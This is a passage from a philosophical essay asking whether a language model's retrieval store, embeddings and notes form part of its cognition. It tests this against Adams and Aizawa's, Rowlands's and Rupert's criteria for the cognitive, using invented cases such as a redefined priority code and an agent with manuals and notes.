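The sentence in the manual changes meaning on Monday, although its text stays the same. Under the firm's new convention, it means that a failed payment server belongs in the least urgent grade, which is false. If the managers instead decided that documents written before Monday keep the old code, the sentence would still be true. Either way, the managers' agreement determines what the sentence means, so its content is derived, as Adams and Aizawa would expect.

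The agreement does not change the embedding, because the embedding model computed it from the sentence's characters, which are the same as before. The sentence still lies close to questions about serious failures, so the search still finds it when someone asks what to repair first. On Tuesday the software computes a new embedding for the glossary entry, but only because the entry's text has changed.

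The model's activity changes only when something different reaches its context window. If the search fetches the new glossary entry along with the manual's sentence, the model can work out that the payment server may wait. If it fetches the sentence alone, the model will probably treat the fault as urgent, because P1 usually means the highest priority in the kind of text it learned from. The model is then like an employee who missed Monday's meeting. Its weights stay the same in both cases, and the firm would have to train the model further to change how they lead it to treat "P1".

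The example distinguishes the text in the store from the model, but it also distinguishes the text from its embeddings, which are in the same store. Being outside the weights therefore does not make content derived.

Adams and Aizawa explain their contrast by a difference in access. People can point to a flag and assign it a meaning, but they cannot pick out the brain state that represents Jones's wish to go to a certain restaurant. They know of the wish from what she says and does. Adams and Aizawa allow that future science might let people identify such brain states, and that people might then control some mental content by convention.

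Engineers already have this access to a language model, since they can record and alter every number in it. Yet if they all agreed that a certain pattern of activity means "least urgent", this would not change how the model handles any fault. The contrast holds for a different reason from the one Adams and Aizawa give. If the model's inner states have content, that content depends on what causes those states and what they cause.

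The contrast is also less sharp for people than Adams and Aizawa suggest. Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that the content of a person's thoughts can depend on how the community uses words, even when the person only half understands them. On this view, an employee who missed the meeting but uses "P1" to mean whatever the firm means by it might have thoughts about the least urgent grade from Monday onwards, even though nothing in her brain has changed. Adams and Aizawa could limit their claim to thoughts that do not rely on public language, but this would exclude much of human thinking and nearly everything that a language model does.

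Even where the contrast holds, it does not show that the model has underived content. If people cannot redefine a state by agreement, the state may have underived content or no content. For example, the managers also cannot change by agreement which key opens the server room, and the shape of a key has no content.

### If the bare model has no underived content

Anyone who takes Searle's view will probably say that a language model has no underived content, because it is not enough like a brain. Nanay (2006) discusses a related charge, that a computer's states are about things only because its programmer's states are. If either view is correct, Adams and Aizawa's condition excludes the store, the weights and everything the network does with them from cognition. The system then has no cognition for the store to be part of.

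A critic of the extended view may welcome this result. But because the condition would treat the weights and the store alike, the critic can't then claim that the weights are the system's real memory and the store only an aid to it, as Inga's brain is her memory and a library book is not. Distinguishing them would require another objection.

The store might still be part of a *user's* cognition. Piredda's argument applies easily in that case, because the user's brain supplies the underived content that the process needs.

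### What could give a model underived content

According to Nanay, those who think computers could have minds usually reply that a computer's content need not be derived from its programmer. In 2006 Nanay found this reply increasingly promising, because successful AI systems were acquiring impressive abilities that nobody had built in. Language models are a good example, since engineers write the training procedure but do not choose what any particular weight will contribute. This removes one reason for calling the model's content derived. Something must still give the model content, though, and theories differ on whether anything does.

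Fodor's theory gives an awkward result for a model trained only on text. Cats affect such a model through the word "cat" and other words about cats. If people stopped using the word "cat" for cats, the trained model would respond to the word as before, but cats would no longer affect it this way. So the link from cats to the model's inner state depends on the link from the word to that state, but not the reverse. By Fodor's test, the state seems to be about the word.

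Human vision poses a similar problem, because cats affect the brain only through patterns of light on the retina. A standard answer is that cats produce countless patterns, and there is no single pattern that all the others depend on. The same answer might apply to a model if one inner state responds to "cat", to words for cats in other languages, to descriptions of cats and, in models that process images, to photographs of them.

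Theories that base content on function are more favourable to the idea that language models have underived content. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask whether the numbers inside a language model can be about the world independently of how people interpret them. They argue that this requires an inner state to carry information about something in the world and to have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. Training can supply the history, since it keeps the changes to the weights that improve the model's results. They conclude that some language models meet both conditions, and that having a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting them.

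A model that learns to predict the next word succeeds by matching text, whether or not the text is true, so the function of its states might be only to track patterns in writing. Mollo and Millière therefore emphasize later training in which people rate the model's answers. If raters favour correct answers, this training will preserve states that track the facts because they track the facts. But raters can also favour answers that merely seem correct, and to that extent the training selects for seeming correct instead.

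Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reach a favourable conclusion by a different argument in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They draw on the view that a name refers to its bearer because a chain of use leads back to that person. Someone who knows almost nothing about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him by repeating a name picked up from others. The text a model learns from has such a history, and they argue this may be enough for the model's words to refer. Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy, in a 2024 commentary, accept this for a narrow class of expressions but warn against extending it to language models' words in general.

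If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's words are about the world, but this does not give the model *underived* content. The word "Peano" in its output would refer to Peano because of how people have used the name, and the same word in a stored document refers to him for the same reason. Their argument addresses the worry that a model's output is meaningless, but it does not show that the model has a kind of content that its store lacks.

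In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald examine the view that all of a model's content is inherited in this way. They show how even newly written sentences could inherit their meaning from the human texts a model learned from, but they raise the difficulty that models can introduce new names for new things. Suppose an agent investigates an unfamiliar fault, calls it "Heron" in its notes and uses the name consistently. If "Heron" refers to that fault, it cannot have inherited this reference from any text in training. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that such cases could be explained if models had beliefs, desires and intentions, and note that on some theories quite simple systems have these.

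### Notes that survive because they work

Suppose Mollo and Millière are right that a history of selection can give a model's inner states underived content. A retrieval store can have a history of selection too. An agent might write many notes, and the surrounding software might delete those that do not lead to better results. After a few months, the remaining notes would be there because they had been useful.

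Most notes do not get their meaning from this history of selection. A note that reads "Restart the router first" already has its content from English, and selection explains only why the agent still has the note. A library that discards useless books ends up with useful ones, but the policy does not give the words in them their meaning. Most of what agents write down therefore still has derived content, as do Clark's paragraphs in Digital Andy's store.

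A different example avoids this problem. Suppose the software attaches short random strings of letters to fault reports and keeps those followed by quicker repairs. One of them, "kvx", happens to make the model check the router first. The software keeps it for reports of slow connections, which router faults usually cause. No one has given "kvx" a meaning, and the managers cannot change what it does by editing the glossary. On theories like Dretske's and Millikan's, the string may have acquired the function of indicating a router fault, or of directing the model to the router. If training gives content to the model's inner states, it is hard to see why selection would not give some to "kvx".

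A critic could object that "kvx" works only because of how the model's weights respond to it, so its content depends on content the model already had. This objection relies on the stricter definition, on which underived content must not depend on earlier content. But a model's training also depends on the content of texts people wrote, so the stricter definition excludes the weights as well as the string. The looser definition, which requires only that underived content be nonconventional, may admit both.

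The embeddings in an ordinary store raise the same issue, even if the store contains no invented strings. They were produced by a network whose training rewarded it for placing similar texts close together. By the argument from selection, an embedding could therefore have the function of indicating what a text is about. Its content would be limited to the topic of a paragraph and would not include, for example, the fact that Clark has a cat.

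It is easier to argue that embeddings have content under Robert Cummins's proposal that a representation has content because its structure matches the structure of what it represents. The distances between embeddings do match similarities between texts. Aizawa objects that the theory implies there is content almost everywhere, because so many things share a structure. Aizawa adds that a town's structure matches its map's just as the map's matches the town's, yet the town does not represent the map. A defender of underived content in embeddings therefore does better to rely on how the embeddings came about and what the search uses them for.

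If a language model has underived content, the requirement of underived content separates its weights from the documents people put in its store, at least when the claim is that a stored sentence is itself a belief. It does not separate the weights from everything outside them. Adams and Aizawa could accept this, since they allow that cognition could occur outside the brain. To keep embeddings and strings like "kvx" out of the system's cognition, they would have to rely on their other requirement, that the content take part in the right kind of process.

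## The requirement of the right kind of process

Adams and Aizawa hold that cognition requires both underived content and a particular kind of causal process, one that obeys laws psychologists could discover. They think the processes in notebooks and databases are not of that kind. If they are right, the embeddings in a retrieval store are not part of a system's cognition, even if they have underived content.

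### Sorting processes by their causes

The requirement rests on the view that two processes can produce the same result and still belong to different scientific kinds. Francis Bacon listed hot things to find out what they had in common. His list included sunlight, bodies rubbed together, piles of damp hay, quicklime sprinkled with water, and strong vinegar, which burns the skin. Later scientists found no single cause behind them. Physics explains the heat of friction, biology explains rotting hay, and chemistry explains the quicklime. Adams and Aizawa expect that different kinds of processes can produce intelligent behaviour too.

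One of their examples is an imaginary program that stores every sensible conversation in a table and looks up each reply. They say this process is not cognitive, because it is nothing like what enables a person to converse. They say the same of the chess programs of 2001, which examined millions or billions of moves, whereas grandmasters seem to consider very few, judging by their eye movements.

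Digital Andy's retrieval store differs from that table because it held paragraphs by Clark rather than ready-made replies, and the language model wrote the answers. The comparison with the table therefore applies only to the step in which the database finds the paragraphs, so it gives a reason to doubt that this step is cognitive, but not that the rest of the process is.

Adams and Aizawa find similar differences between Otto and Inga. To find the address, Otto has to pick up his notebook, turn to a page and read it, which takes movement and vision. Inga recalls the address without doing any of this, using a capacity of the brain that Otto has lost.

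They do not say which processes are cognitive, and they compare cognitive science today to the study of the planets before Newton. Their confidence comes from mature sciences, which have usually ended up classifying things by their causes. Without a theory, the requirement is hard to apply to an unfamiliar case, because any two processes differ in some way and nobody can say which differences matter.

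*In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (Wheeler, 2010) argues that differences in mechanism sometimes don't matter. Vertebrates and fruit flies both have enzymes that break down alcohol, though the enzymes have unrelated structures and use different chemical reactions. If biologists can recognise one function in two mechanisms, psychologists might be able to as well. However, everyone agrees on what the enzymes do, whereas critics deny that Otto's notebook does the job of memory.

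### Too many kinds of tool

Experiments on human memory have found that people who study a list tend to remember the first and last items best (the primacy and recency effects), and that they remember more if they can group items into larger units. Adams and Aizawa think the chances are "slim to none" that any laws like these could cover people together with everything they use as a reminder, including photo albums, address books, databases and strings around a finger. They call this collection a motley.

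Adams and Aizawa recognise that some scientific categories ignore mechanism. Physicists class pendulums, radio signals and orbiting pairs of stars as oscillators because they all behave periodically. Clark adds that one type of mathematical law describes the sizes of cities, the frequencies of words and the avalanches in sandpiles. He suggests that a common framework of storing, transforming and retrieving information might cover both Otto's notebook and his biological memory. Adams and Aizawa reply that the possibility of such a framework is not evidence for it. DVD players and digital cameras also process information, so the framework would have to be specifically cognitive to support Clark's view.

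Clark also points out that cognition inside the head may turn out to involve many different kinds of processes. For example, the visual processing that guides action may work differently from the processing that produces visual experience. Adams and Aizawa accept that brains contain many mechanisms, but argue that genes and development limit their number, while people can build tools on any principle they like. They add that even if brain processes were just as varied, they could still differ from those in tools.

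The variety of tools is a good reason to doubt that tool use in general extends the mind, but Clark says that he and Chalmers never claimed that it does. The objection is weaker against a narrow class of tools that share a mechanism. Stores searched by comparing embeddings all work in much the same way, so someone studying language models connected to them would not face such variety. Retrieval stores in general vary more, since an agent can also search by keyword, follow an index or open a file of its own notes.

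### Memory effects that a notebook lacks

Rupert, in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, makes the comparison with human memory more precise. One finding he uses is negative transfer, in which earlier learning makes new learning harder. Experimenters ask people to memorise pairs of names, such as those of married couples, until they can give the wife's name on hearing the husband's. The experimenters then say that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and ask people to learn the new pairs, so that John, for example, is now married to Mary instead of Sally. People learn these pairs significantly more slowly than the first list, and more slowly than they would learn a list of entirely new names.

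Rupert then imagines the same task with a notepad. The person writes down the first list, uses it and sets it aside, then writes down the second. On hearing "John", the person looks at the second list and reads "Mary". The old pairs cause no interference, and the person does not gradually improve with practice, because they can give every answer correctly the first time.

His other main finding is the generation effect, in which people remember things better when they make their own connections between them. In a 1969 experiment, Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower gave one group sentences that linked pairs of words, such as "The cow chased the ball". Another group made up their own linking sentences. The experimenters later gave both groups the first word of each pair, and the people who had made up sentences recalled the second word significantly more often.

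Rupert imagines looking for this effect in notebooks. An experimenter records the pairs in people's notebooks with linking sentences, which some people compose themselves and others receive from the experimenter. Everyone may consult their notebook during the test, so both groups can read the answers and should do equally well. Letting people write the entries themselves should make no difference, because composing a sentence does not make its page easier to find. Even if it did, putting all the pairs on one page could remove the advantage.

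Rupert did not run these notebook experiments, but his predictions are hard to doubt. He concludes that such effects are unavoidable in human memory and at most optional in notebooks, and that psychologists should therefore treat the two as different kinds.

Searching a store by embeddings cannot produce a generation effect, because a sentence gets the same embedding whether the model or an engineer wrote it. An agent might word its notes in a way that suits its later searches, but the same words would work just as well if someone else had written them.

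Interference is more likely in a retrieval store than in Rupert's notepad, because his imagined subject sets the old list aside. Suppose a store contains both "John is married to Sally" and "John is married to Mary". Both closely match the question "Who is John's wife?", so the search may return both or only the outdated one. An engineer can prevent this by deleting the old sentence or ranking recent entries higher, whereas nobody can delete a single pair from a person's memory so easily. The interference is therefore optional, as Rupert says of outside aids.

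### How closely a process must resemble human memory

Wheeler (2015), in *A Tale of Two Dilemmas*, argues that if psychologists met a person who stored and retrieved information normally but showed no generation effect, they would not conclude that the person had no memory. If so, the effect is a feature of how human memory happens to work, not a requirement for being memory, and a notebook could lack it and still count as memory.

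Wheeler accepts the kind of differences Rupert describes, but denies that the details of human memory should be the standard. He compares the parity principle to equality before the law. Two citizens have a right to equal treatment, and the law defines correct treatment for both, rather than the way the courts treat one of them. Similarly, Wheeler wants an account of cognition that does not depend on where a process takes place, so that it can apply equally to brains and notebooks. This answers the charge of unfair comparison, but someone still has to supply the account.

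One candidate is a broad category that Rupert calls generic memory, which covers any access to stored information. By this definition, someone who lived in a library would remember everything in its books. Rupert argues that such a category explains very little, because what people can do with information depends on how they get it. A person who has to search the shelves behaves differently from one who can recall the answer.

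Wheeler describes how Rupert later turned this into a dilemma. If psychologists define memory by its fine details, notebooks don't qualify. A broader definition would include them, but memory would then no longer be a natural kind, a category that reflects a real unity in nature and supports scientific explanation. It would be more like "Bell Labs research", a convenient label for inventions that share an origin but little else. Rupert proposes that for a broad category to be more than a label, scientists should be able to get from a model of one member to a model of another by "tweaking and extending" it, for example by adding a term or changing a parameter.

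Wheeler replies that some extended systems might qualify even on a detailed definition. The philosopher William Bechtel suggests that people reason in language and mathematics through interactions between neural networks in the brain and symbols outside it. Some psychologists explain such reasoning as manipulating symbols according to rules, and Wheeler argues that the brain and the outside symbols could do this together. A language model that works with retrieved text has a similar arrangement. But Bechtel seems to think that only the inner network is cognitive, so the example doesn't settle whether the symbols are part of the thinking or tools for it.

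### A Martian with a library in its head

Many functionalists believe that a Martian could have a mind even if its body were made of different materials and its memory worked differently in detail. Mark Sprevak calls this the Martian intuition and argues that it leads to far more extended cognition than Clark and Chalmers want. Drayson (2010), in *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind*, sets out the argument and disputes it. It runs roughly as follows:

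1. A Martian's memory could consist of ink marks inside its head, or could work like a library or the internet.
2. If so, those inner resources would be part of the Martian's cognition.
3. By the parity principle, a process that works the same way outside a person's head has an equal claim to be part of that person's cognition.
4. Therefore notebooks, libraries and the internet are part of the cognition of the people who use them.

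Sprevak pushes this further with the example of a program on his computer that calculates dates in the Mayan calendar. He has never used it and doesn't know it is there. A Martian could be born with the same program in its brain and never use it either. If the program would be one of the Martian's cognitive processes, then by the parity principle the copy on Sprevak's computer is one of his. He finds this absurd and concludes that functionalism is false. Functionalists could avoid the result by requiring a closer match with human psychology, but that would probably exclude Otto's notebook too.

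The same reasoning applies to a database that an agent has permission to search but never does. We can imagine a Martian born with the same records and the same search procedure in its head. If those records are part of the Martian's memory, then the database is part of the agent's memory, and so is every other database the agent could search.

Clark and Chalmers seem to have an answer, since Otto constantly uses his notebook and automatically trusts it. Sprevak objects that much of what goes on in people's heads would fail these conditions. For example, the visual system uses information about eye position that the person can't directly access. Drayson replies that Clark and Chalmers were describing what is typical of beliefs, not what makes any process cognitive. This keeps the unused program from counting as a belief, but Drayson admits that defenders would need a similar list of conditions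 for every other type of mental state.

Drayson also reports Wheeler's objection to the second step. The Martian intuition is that a creature built differently from us could have mental states like ours, not that everything in its head is mental. If surgeons put a pocket calculator in someone's skull, we could still ask whether the person thinks with it or merely consults it. This objection succeeds against the calendar program, but it also weakens the appeal to Martians in defence of notebooks, because imagining ink marks in a Martian's head doesn't by itself show that they are memories.

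According to *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians*, a functionalist could accept Martian minds without counting unused computer programs as part of ours, because whether a state counts as mental could depend on how it relates to other states. A human belief might have to be connected to consciousness or deliberate judgement in ways that a notebook entry is not, while Martians could have their own set of connected states. However, there is no agreed set of mental states that a language model's stored passages would have to be connected to.

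### The regularities of search, reading and recall

Digital Andy could get information by searching its store, reading the text in its context window, or drawing on its weights. These processes succeed and fail in different ways.

Search depends on the distances between embeddings, as the question about Lolo showed, and it also has a mathematical limit. Suppose each embedding were a single number, and software scored each passage by multiplying its number by the question's. A positive number for the question would rank the passages from highest number to lowest, and a negative number would reverse the order. With three passages, no question could make the passages with the highest and lowest numbers the top two results, because the middle one would always rank above one of them.

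Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the length of the embeddings always limits which sets of passages a search can return, although longer embeddings allow more sets. They also built a test with 50,000 short texts about what various people like, in which each question had two correct texts. The top hundred results from leading embedding models included fewer than a fifth of the correct texts, while an ordinary keyword search did far better. The limit therefore applies to embedding-based search, not to stores in general.

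Reading from the context window depends more on where information appears and what surrounds it. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that language models of the time used a passage best when it was near the beginning or end of their input. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapted a test of interference from psychology, giving models a series of updates to a set of values and asking only for the latest ones. The latest values appeared just before the question, but accuracy fell steadily as the number of earlier updates grew, and the models tended to answer with outdated values. Telling them to ignore the earlier updates helped little.

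A model's recall from its weights depends on its training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues found that models answered a factual question more accurately when more of their training documents were relevant to it. All these effects may be smaller in newer models, but the measurements support the critics' claim that searching a store differs from what happens inside a network. They also show differences between two processes inside the network.

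### Whose laws set the standard

If human memory is the standard, a critic cannot easily accept the weights as memory and reject everything else. Of the three processes, reading from the context window most resembles the human findings. In both, older information interferes with newer information, and items at the beginning and end have an advantage. The weights are harder to compare, because telling a model two lists of couples in conversation would test how it reads its context, not how its weights store what it learns. Further training can damage a model's earlier abilities, but this resembles a different human effect, in which new learning disrupts old memories.

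Similar patterns can come from different processes. Adams and Aizawa point out that water molecules behave in corresponding ways when ice melts and when water evaporates, but melting and evaporation are different processes. On their view, someone would have to show that interference has the same underlying cause in people and language models. Until then, the human standard gives no clear reason to count either the weights or the context window as memory.

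A critic could instead use the model's own processes as the standard, and argue that searching the store is not cognitive because it works differently from recalling something from the weights. Adams and Aizawa can start from human remembering because everyone agrees that it is cognitive, but there is no such agreement about anything a language model does. The critic therefore needs a separate reason to think that recall from the weights is cognitive.

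The search is also more like some of the model's own processing than its separate software suggests. Most language models read their context through a mechanism called attention. For each piece of text, the network computes a list of numbers called a query, and it compares this with lists called keys, which it computes from the pieces available to it. If sᵢ is the score for how well the query matches the key of piece i, that piece receives the weight

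exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the pieces. Pieces with a larger weight contribute more to the result. The system that Lewis and colleagues built turns the match between a question's embedding and a passage's embedding into p(z | x) by the same formula, with the sum running over passages.

Search and attention might therefore belong to one kind by Rupert's test of tweaking and extending a model. They still differ greatly. The network repeats the attention calculation many times in successive layers and blends the results, whereas a simple retrieval system searches once and passes on whole paragraphs. The test sets no limit on how many changes a scientist can make before a model describes a new kind of process, so critics and defenders of the extended view could both appeal to it.

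### Rowlands's four conditions

In *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, Rowlands (2009) rejects the assumption that an outside process must resemble an inner one to be cognitive. Outside resources are useful because they do things that brains can't or don't do. A notebook whose entries faded or got mixed up, as human memories do, would be of little help to Otto.

If resemblance is not the test, Rowlands needs another reason to count an outside process as cognitive. He proposes four conditions that are together sufficient:

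1. The process involves manipulating or transforming structures that carry information.
2. Its proper function is to make information available, to a subject or to later processing, that would otherwise be unavailable.
3. It does so by producing a representational state in a subject.
4. It belongs to that subject.

A proper function is what something is supposed to do because of its history, whether or not it succeeds. Rowlands draws the first three conditions from David Marr's theory of vision, which confines visual processing to the head. In Marr's theory, the visual system turns the pattern of light on the retina into successively richer representations, each making new information available to the next stage.

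Rowlands argues that some external processes meet the same three conditions. His example is a Peruvian official who records information in knotted cords. Tying a knot changes a structure that carries information. The knot's function is to preserve something the official would otherwise forget, and reading it later produces a perception and then a belief. To satisfy critics such as Adams and Aizawa, Rowlands assumes that this resulting state must have underived content, though the knot need not.

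Digital Andy's search meets the first two conditions, since it transforms the user's question and engineers built it to supply information that the model might lack. It has this function even when the weights already contain the answer, because a process can have a function that it does not fulfil every time. Whether the search meets the third condition depends on who the subject is. It clearly does if the subject is a user who reads the reply and forms a belief about Clark's cat. If the subject is the bare model, the search meets the condition only if the model's inner states have underived content.

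The first three conditions are too easy to meet. Rowlands notes that the processes inside a telescope or a pocket calculator would meet them, because they transform information and lead to a representation in the user. The fourth condition is meant to exclude these processes. Rowlands also uses it against cognitive bloat, arguing that nobody owns the entries in a telephone directory in the relevant way.

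Rowlands argues that a process belongs to a subject when it is integrated in the right way with the subject's other processes, wherever it takes place. He imagines a person whose digestive tract runs through someone else's body and back, so that the other person's enzymes help break down the food. The digestion still belongs to the person who ate the food and receives the energy from it. By this standard, a search that runs on a computer shared by a thousand companies could still belong to the one system that needs the result.

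In the digestion case, however, the same person eats the food and benefits from it. In Digital Andy, the app starts a search to answer the user's question, so the ownership condition raises the agency problem again. An agent that searches its own notes and acts on them is closer to the digestion case, but it is still an open question whether the owner is the model alone or the whole system.

Rowlands suspects, without defending the idea, that cognitive processes ultimately belong to a subject by being integrated into the subject's conscious life. If so, a system without consciousness would own no cognitive processes, and the search could at most belong to the user. He also argues that ownership is no harder to explain for extended processes than for those inside the head. That is a fair reply in Otto's case, because both sides agree that Otto is a subject with cognitive processes. But before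 they can apply the fourth condition to a retrieval system, they have to agree on which of the model, the app and the whole system, if any, is a subject.

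## The view that cognition belongs to a lasting, integrated system

Rowlands's ownership condition leaves open which thing is the subject, and Rupert starts from that question. On his view, a process is cognitive because it takes place in a cognitive system, so the task is to find out which mechanisms make up that system. His 2009 book, *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind*, identifies cognitive states with the states of an integrated set of mechanisms that contribute "causally and distinctively" to cognitive phenomena. Because this test requires neither a theory of meaning nor a comparison with the details of human memory, a retrieval store could fail it even if its embeddings have underived content, or pass it even if searching the store is nothing like remembering.

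### Why one system might be enough

Rupert's *Extended cognition and the priority of cognitive systems* (2010) opposes the extended view with one argument from simplicity and another about where cognitive systems end. His *What Is a Cognitive System?* (2019) combines them, beginning with the successes of psychology. Researchers test people with varying materials and under varying conditions, and still find consistent patterns, such as in how children come to understand that other people can have false beliefs, and in how some patients with brain damage ignore one side of what is in front of them. These patterns would be mysterious unless something fairly stable and coherent inside each person produced them. Rupert infers that there is at least one integrated cognitive system inside the skin. He admits that concluding there is *only* one at this point would beg the question.

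Rupert next argues that there is no reason to posit a further cognitive system beyond the one inside the person. When a Scrabble player rearranges the tiles on the rack to find a word, a defender of the embedded view describes the tiles, a system inside the player, and the exchanges between the two. A defender of the extended view, who already accepts the inner system, needs all the same elements but also claims that together they form a further cognitive system. In Rupert's view, this added claim explains nothing new.

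The same reasoning applies to retrieval. An engineer can explain Digital Andy's answer about Lolo the cat by describing the network, the database, the app and the paragraph that reached the context window. Calling them all one cognitive system would not change any prediction about the answers. *The Library Theorem* suggests a possible reply, since a model with an indexed store has an advantage that neither has alone. But the formula for that advantage requires only the store's size, the index's shape and a model that follows the index, so someone who regards the index as a tool can use the same formula.

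The first step of the argument is harder to apply to language models. Researchers do find consistent patterns in how a given network handles different inputs, such as using text near the beginning and end better than text in the middle. These patterns are evidence of something stable inside the network, but there is no agreement that it is cognitive, as there already is for people.

Clark (2010), in *Finding the Mind*, accepts that both descriptions are possible but denies that the larger system has no role in explanation. He imagines a creature, Metamorpho, that grows legs, wings and eyes from whatever is around, including metal and bits of tree, and later loses them. Only its trunk lasts, and the trunk can neither perceive nor move about. A biologist studying a genetic fault might focus on the trunk, but for most purposes the creature is the whole animal currently walking around. Clark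 thinks human minds are similar, so cognitive science should both explain how brains recruit outside resources and study the combinations that result. Trott similarly suggests asking, of software built on language models, what belongs to the system that performs a given operation. That system might include only the web pages used for that operation and no others.

Clark gives a good reason to study temporary combinations, but that reason does not show that they are extended minds. Scientists also study a sailor and a boat together, and Clark agrees that a sailor and a boat do not form an extended mind. He doubts that science can settle the dispute in any straightforward way.

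Rupert acknowledges a limit to his argument. Anyone who believes in the inner system should be able to explain what makes its parts one system, and anything else that fits the explanation must count too, wherever it is. Simplicity is therefore a reason only against adding a different kind of system. If an agent and its store were integrated in the same way as the mechanisms inside a person, Rupert would have to accept them as a cognitive system.

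### Measuring integration by co-contribution

Rupert observes that most successful models of cognition separate a lasting architecture from the changing things that help it produce behaviour on a particular occasion. Even a robot with no central controller has mechanisms that are clearly distinct from the soda cans it picks up. In his co-contribution account, Rupert tries to explain what makes such an architecture a single system. He proposes that a cognitive system is a collection of mechanisms that contribute in overlapping groups to a wide range of intelligent behaviour. He reasons that intelligence is above all flexible, and that people seem to achieve this flexibility through many mechanisms that can work together in different combinations.

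He makes the proposal precise in seven steps, which apply to a given subject at a given time:

1. List the mechanisms that have made a distinctive causal contribution to any form of intelligent behaviour, and form every possible group of two or more.
2. Split each group into two parts in every possible way. For each form of behaviour, find the probability that one part contributes, given that everything in the other part does.
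3. Rank all these probabilities.
4. Find the natural gap between the high ones and the low ones.
5. Count how often each mechanism appears in the entries above the gap, and rank the mechanisms by this count.
6. Find the gap between the mechanisms that appear often and those that do not.
7. The cognitive system consists of all the mechanisms above this second gap, and nothing else.

Rupert illustrates the procedure with four mechanisms that help someone avoid obstacles. One detects edges, one computes distance from the difference between the two eyes' images, one works out shape from shading, and one controls movement. The number of probabilities grows quickly even for this one behaviour.

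| Size of group | Groups of that size | Probabilities for each group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Three | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Four | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| All sizes | 11 | | 50 |

The fourteen probabilities for the full group of four mechanisms are four for one mechanism given the other three, four for three mechanisms given the fourth, and six for two mechanisms given the other two. In general, n mechanisms yield 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1 probabilities for each form of behaviour, which is 57,002 for ten mechanisms. Rupert does not expect anyone to carry out the whole calculation, because the steps are meant to describe what integration is.

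Most of the fifty probabilities in his example should be high, because the three visual mechanisms nearly always work together. If we know only that movement control is contributing, the probability that shape-from-shading is too may be lower, since people can cross a familiar room in the dark. If edge detection is also contributing, the person is probably using sight, and the probability rises again.

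A special-purpose tool might have high probabilities for the one task it serves, but it will rarely appear in the entries for other tasks, so it will score poorly at the fifth step. Rupert therefore thinks cognition usually stays within the body. He leaves open the possibility that something like a phone could count as part of cognition if it contributed to many kinds of behaviour alongside a changing set of other mechanisms.

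### Modules, ageing brains and ambient light

Clark, who credits the philosopher Georg Theiner with the argument, objects that the account might exclude too much of the brain. If the brain consists largely of modules, which each do a specialised job in relative isolation, many of them might take part in too few tasks to count as part of cognition. The account would then treat those modules as sources of input to a small, "perhaps almost vanishing" cognitive system.

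Rupert replies that the account does not require mechanisms to interact. Two people's donations to a charity can be correlated even if neither person influences the other. Similarly, part of the visual system and the mechanism that analyses sentences might usually contribute together, because people tend to look at whoever they are talking to. Isolated modules can therefore be highly likely to contribute together.

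This answers only part of the objection. Clark also worried that a module might contribute to too narrow a range of tasks, which is a different problem from a lack of interaction. A mechanism used only for recognising faces would have the same disadvantage at the fifth step as a special-purpose tool. Rupert could accept that such a mechanism lies outside the cognitive system, but then being in the brain would not guarantee that something is part of that system.

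De Brigard (2017), in *Cognitive systems and the changing brain*, argues that an account of cognitive systems must allow for mechanisms that change over time while their function stays stable. As people age, for example, some tasks rely less on areas towards the back of the brain and more on areas towards the front. Rupert answers that his account never required a person to use the same mechanisms for life, or even on two successive occasions. He also denies that it depends on how often a mechanism operates. To illustrate, he says that he has seen the band Yes twice, both times with the singer Jon Anderson, so the probability of his seeing Anderson given that he is at a Yes concert is 1, even though he rarely does either.

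Rupert concedes that this creates another problem. A guest who happened to appear at both concerts would also get a probability of 1, and old events may no longer reflect what a mechanism is disposed to do. In his example, a mechanism contributes alongside twelve others. Counting only pairs, it appears 24 times above the gap, twice for each partner. If it falls out of use while the others remain in use, the probability that it contributes, given that any one of the others does, drops. The probability that each of the others contributes, given that it does, stays high because of its past, so it still appears 12 times.

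He therefore makes two changes. The probabilities should reflect what the mechanisms *would* contribute in realistic situations, as well as what they have contributed, which reduces the disused mechanism's count to 0. Researchers might also discount probabilities that rest on very few events. For retrieval systems, the first change means that a store stops counting once engineers disconnect it, whatever its record, and that a store could count before anyone has used it much, if it is available for many kinds of task.

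In *Dynamic Cognitive Systems*, De Brigard proposes modeling a cognitive system as a network that changes over time. Such a model could represent changes in the brain's structure while performance stays stable.

In *Critical Notice* (2010), a review of Rupert's book, Colin Klein raised two more objections, which Rupert reports. One concerns mechanisms of executive control, which keep a person on task partly by suppressing other responses. They work with many different mechanisms, so they may not often work with any particular one. Rupert replies that few people could write, or do much else that is intelligent, without some executive control. When any other mechanism is contributing, executive control probably is too, so it will appear many times.

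Klein also objects that Rupert's account might make light part of the mind, because light contributes to everything people do by sight. Oxygen raises a similar problem, but Rupert can exclude it because it supports digestion as much as thought, so its contribution is not distinctive. The same reasoning excludes a retrieval system's power supply. Light, however, does contribute distinctively to vision. In 2009 Rupert excluded it by appealing to the narrow channels through which perception takes in information, but he later accepted Klein's criticism that this assumed the extended view was false. He now answers that light is not a mechanism and that no particular photon contributes repeatedly, while a cognitive system consists of particular mechanisms that remain in place and can keep contributing.

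### An agent with manuals and notes

The following example is invented and uses made-up numbers. A company has an agent that answers product questions, writes code, plans projects, drafts letters and analyses data. It has four mechanisms:

- W, the language network
- R, the reading of the context window
- S, a searchable store of product manuals
- M, notes that the agent writes and later consults

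W and R contribute to every episode. M contributes to 80% of the episodes of each type, independently of the others. S also contributes independently, to 90% of the product questions but only 2% of the episodes of each other type.

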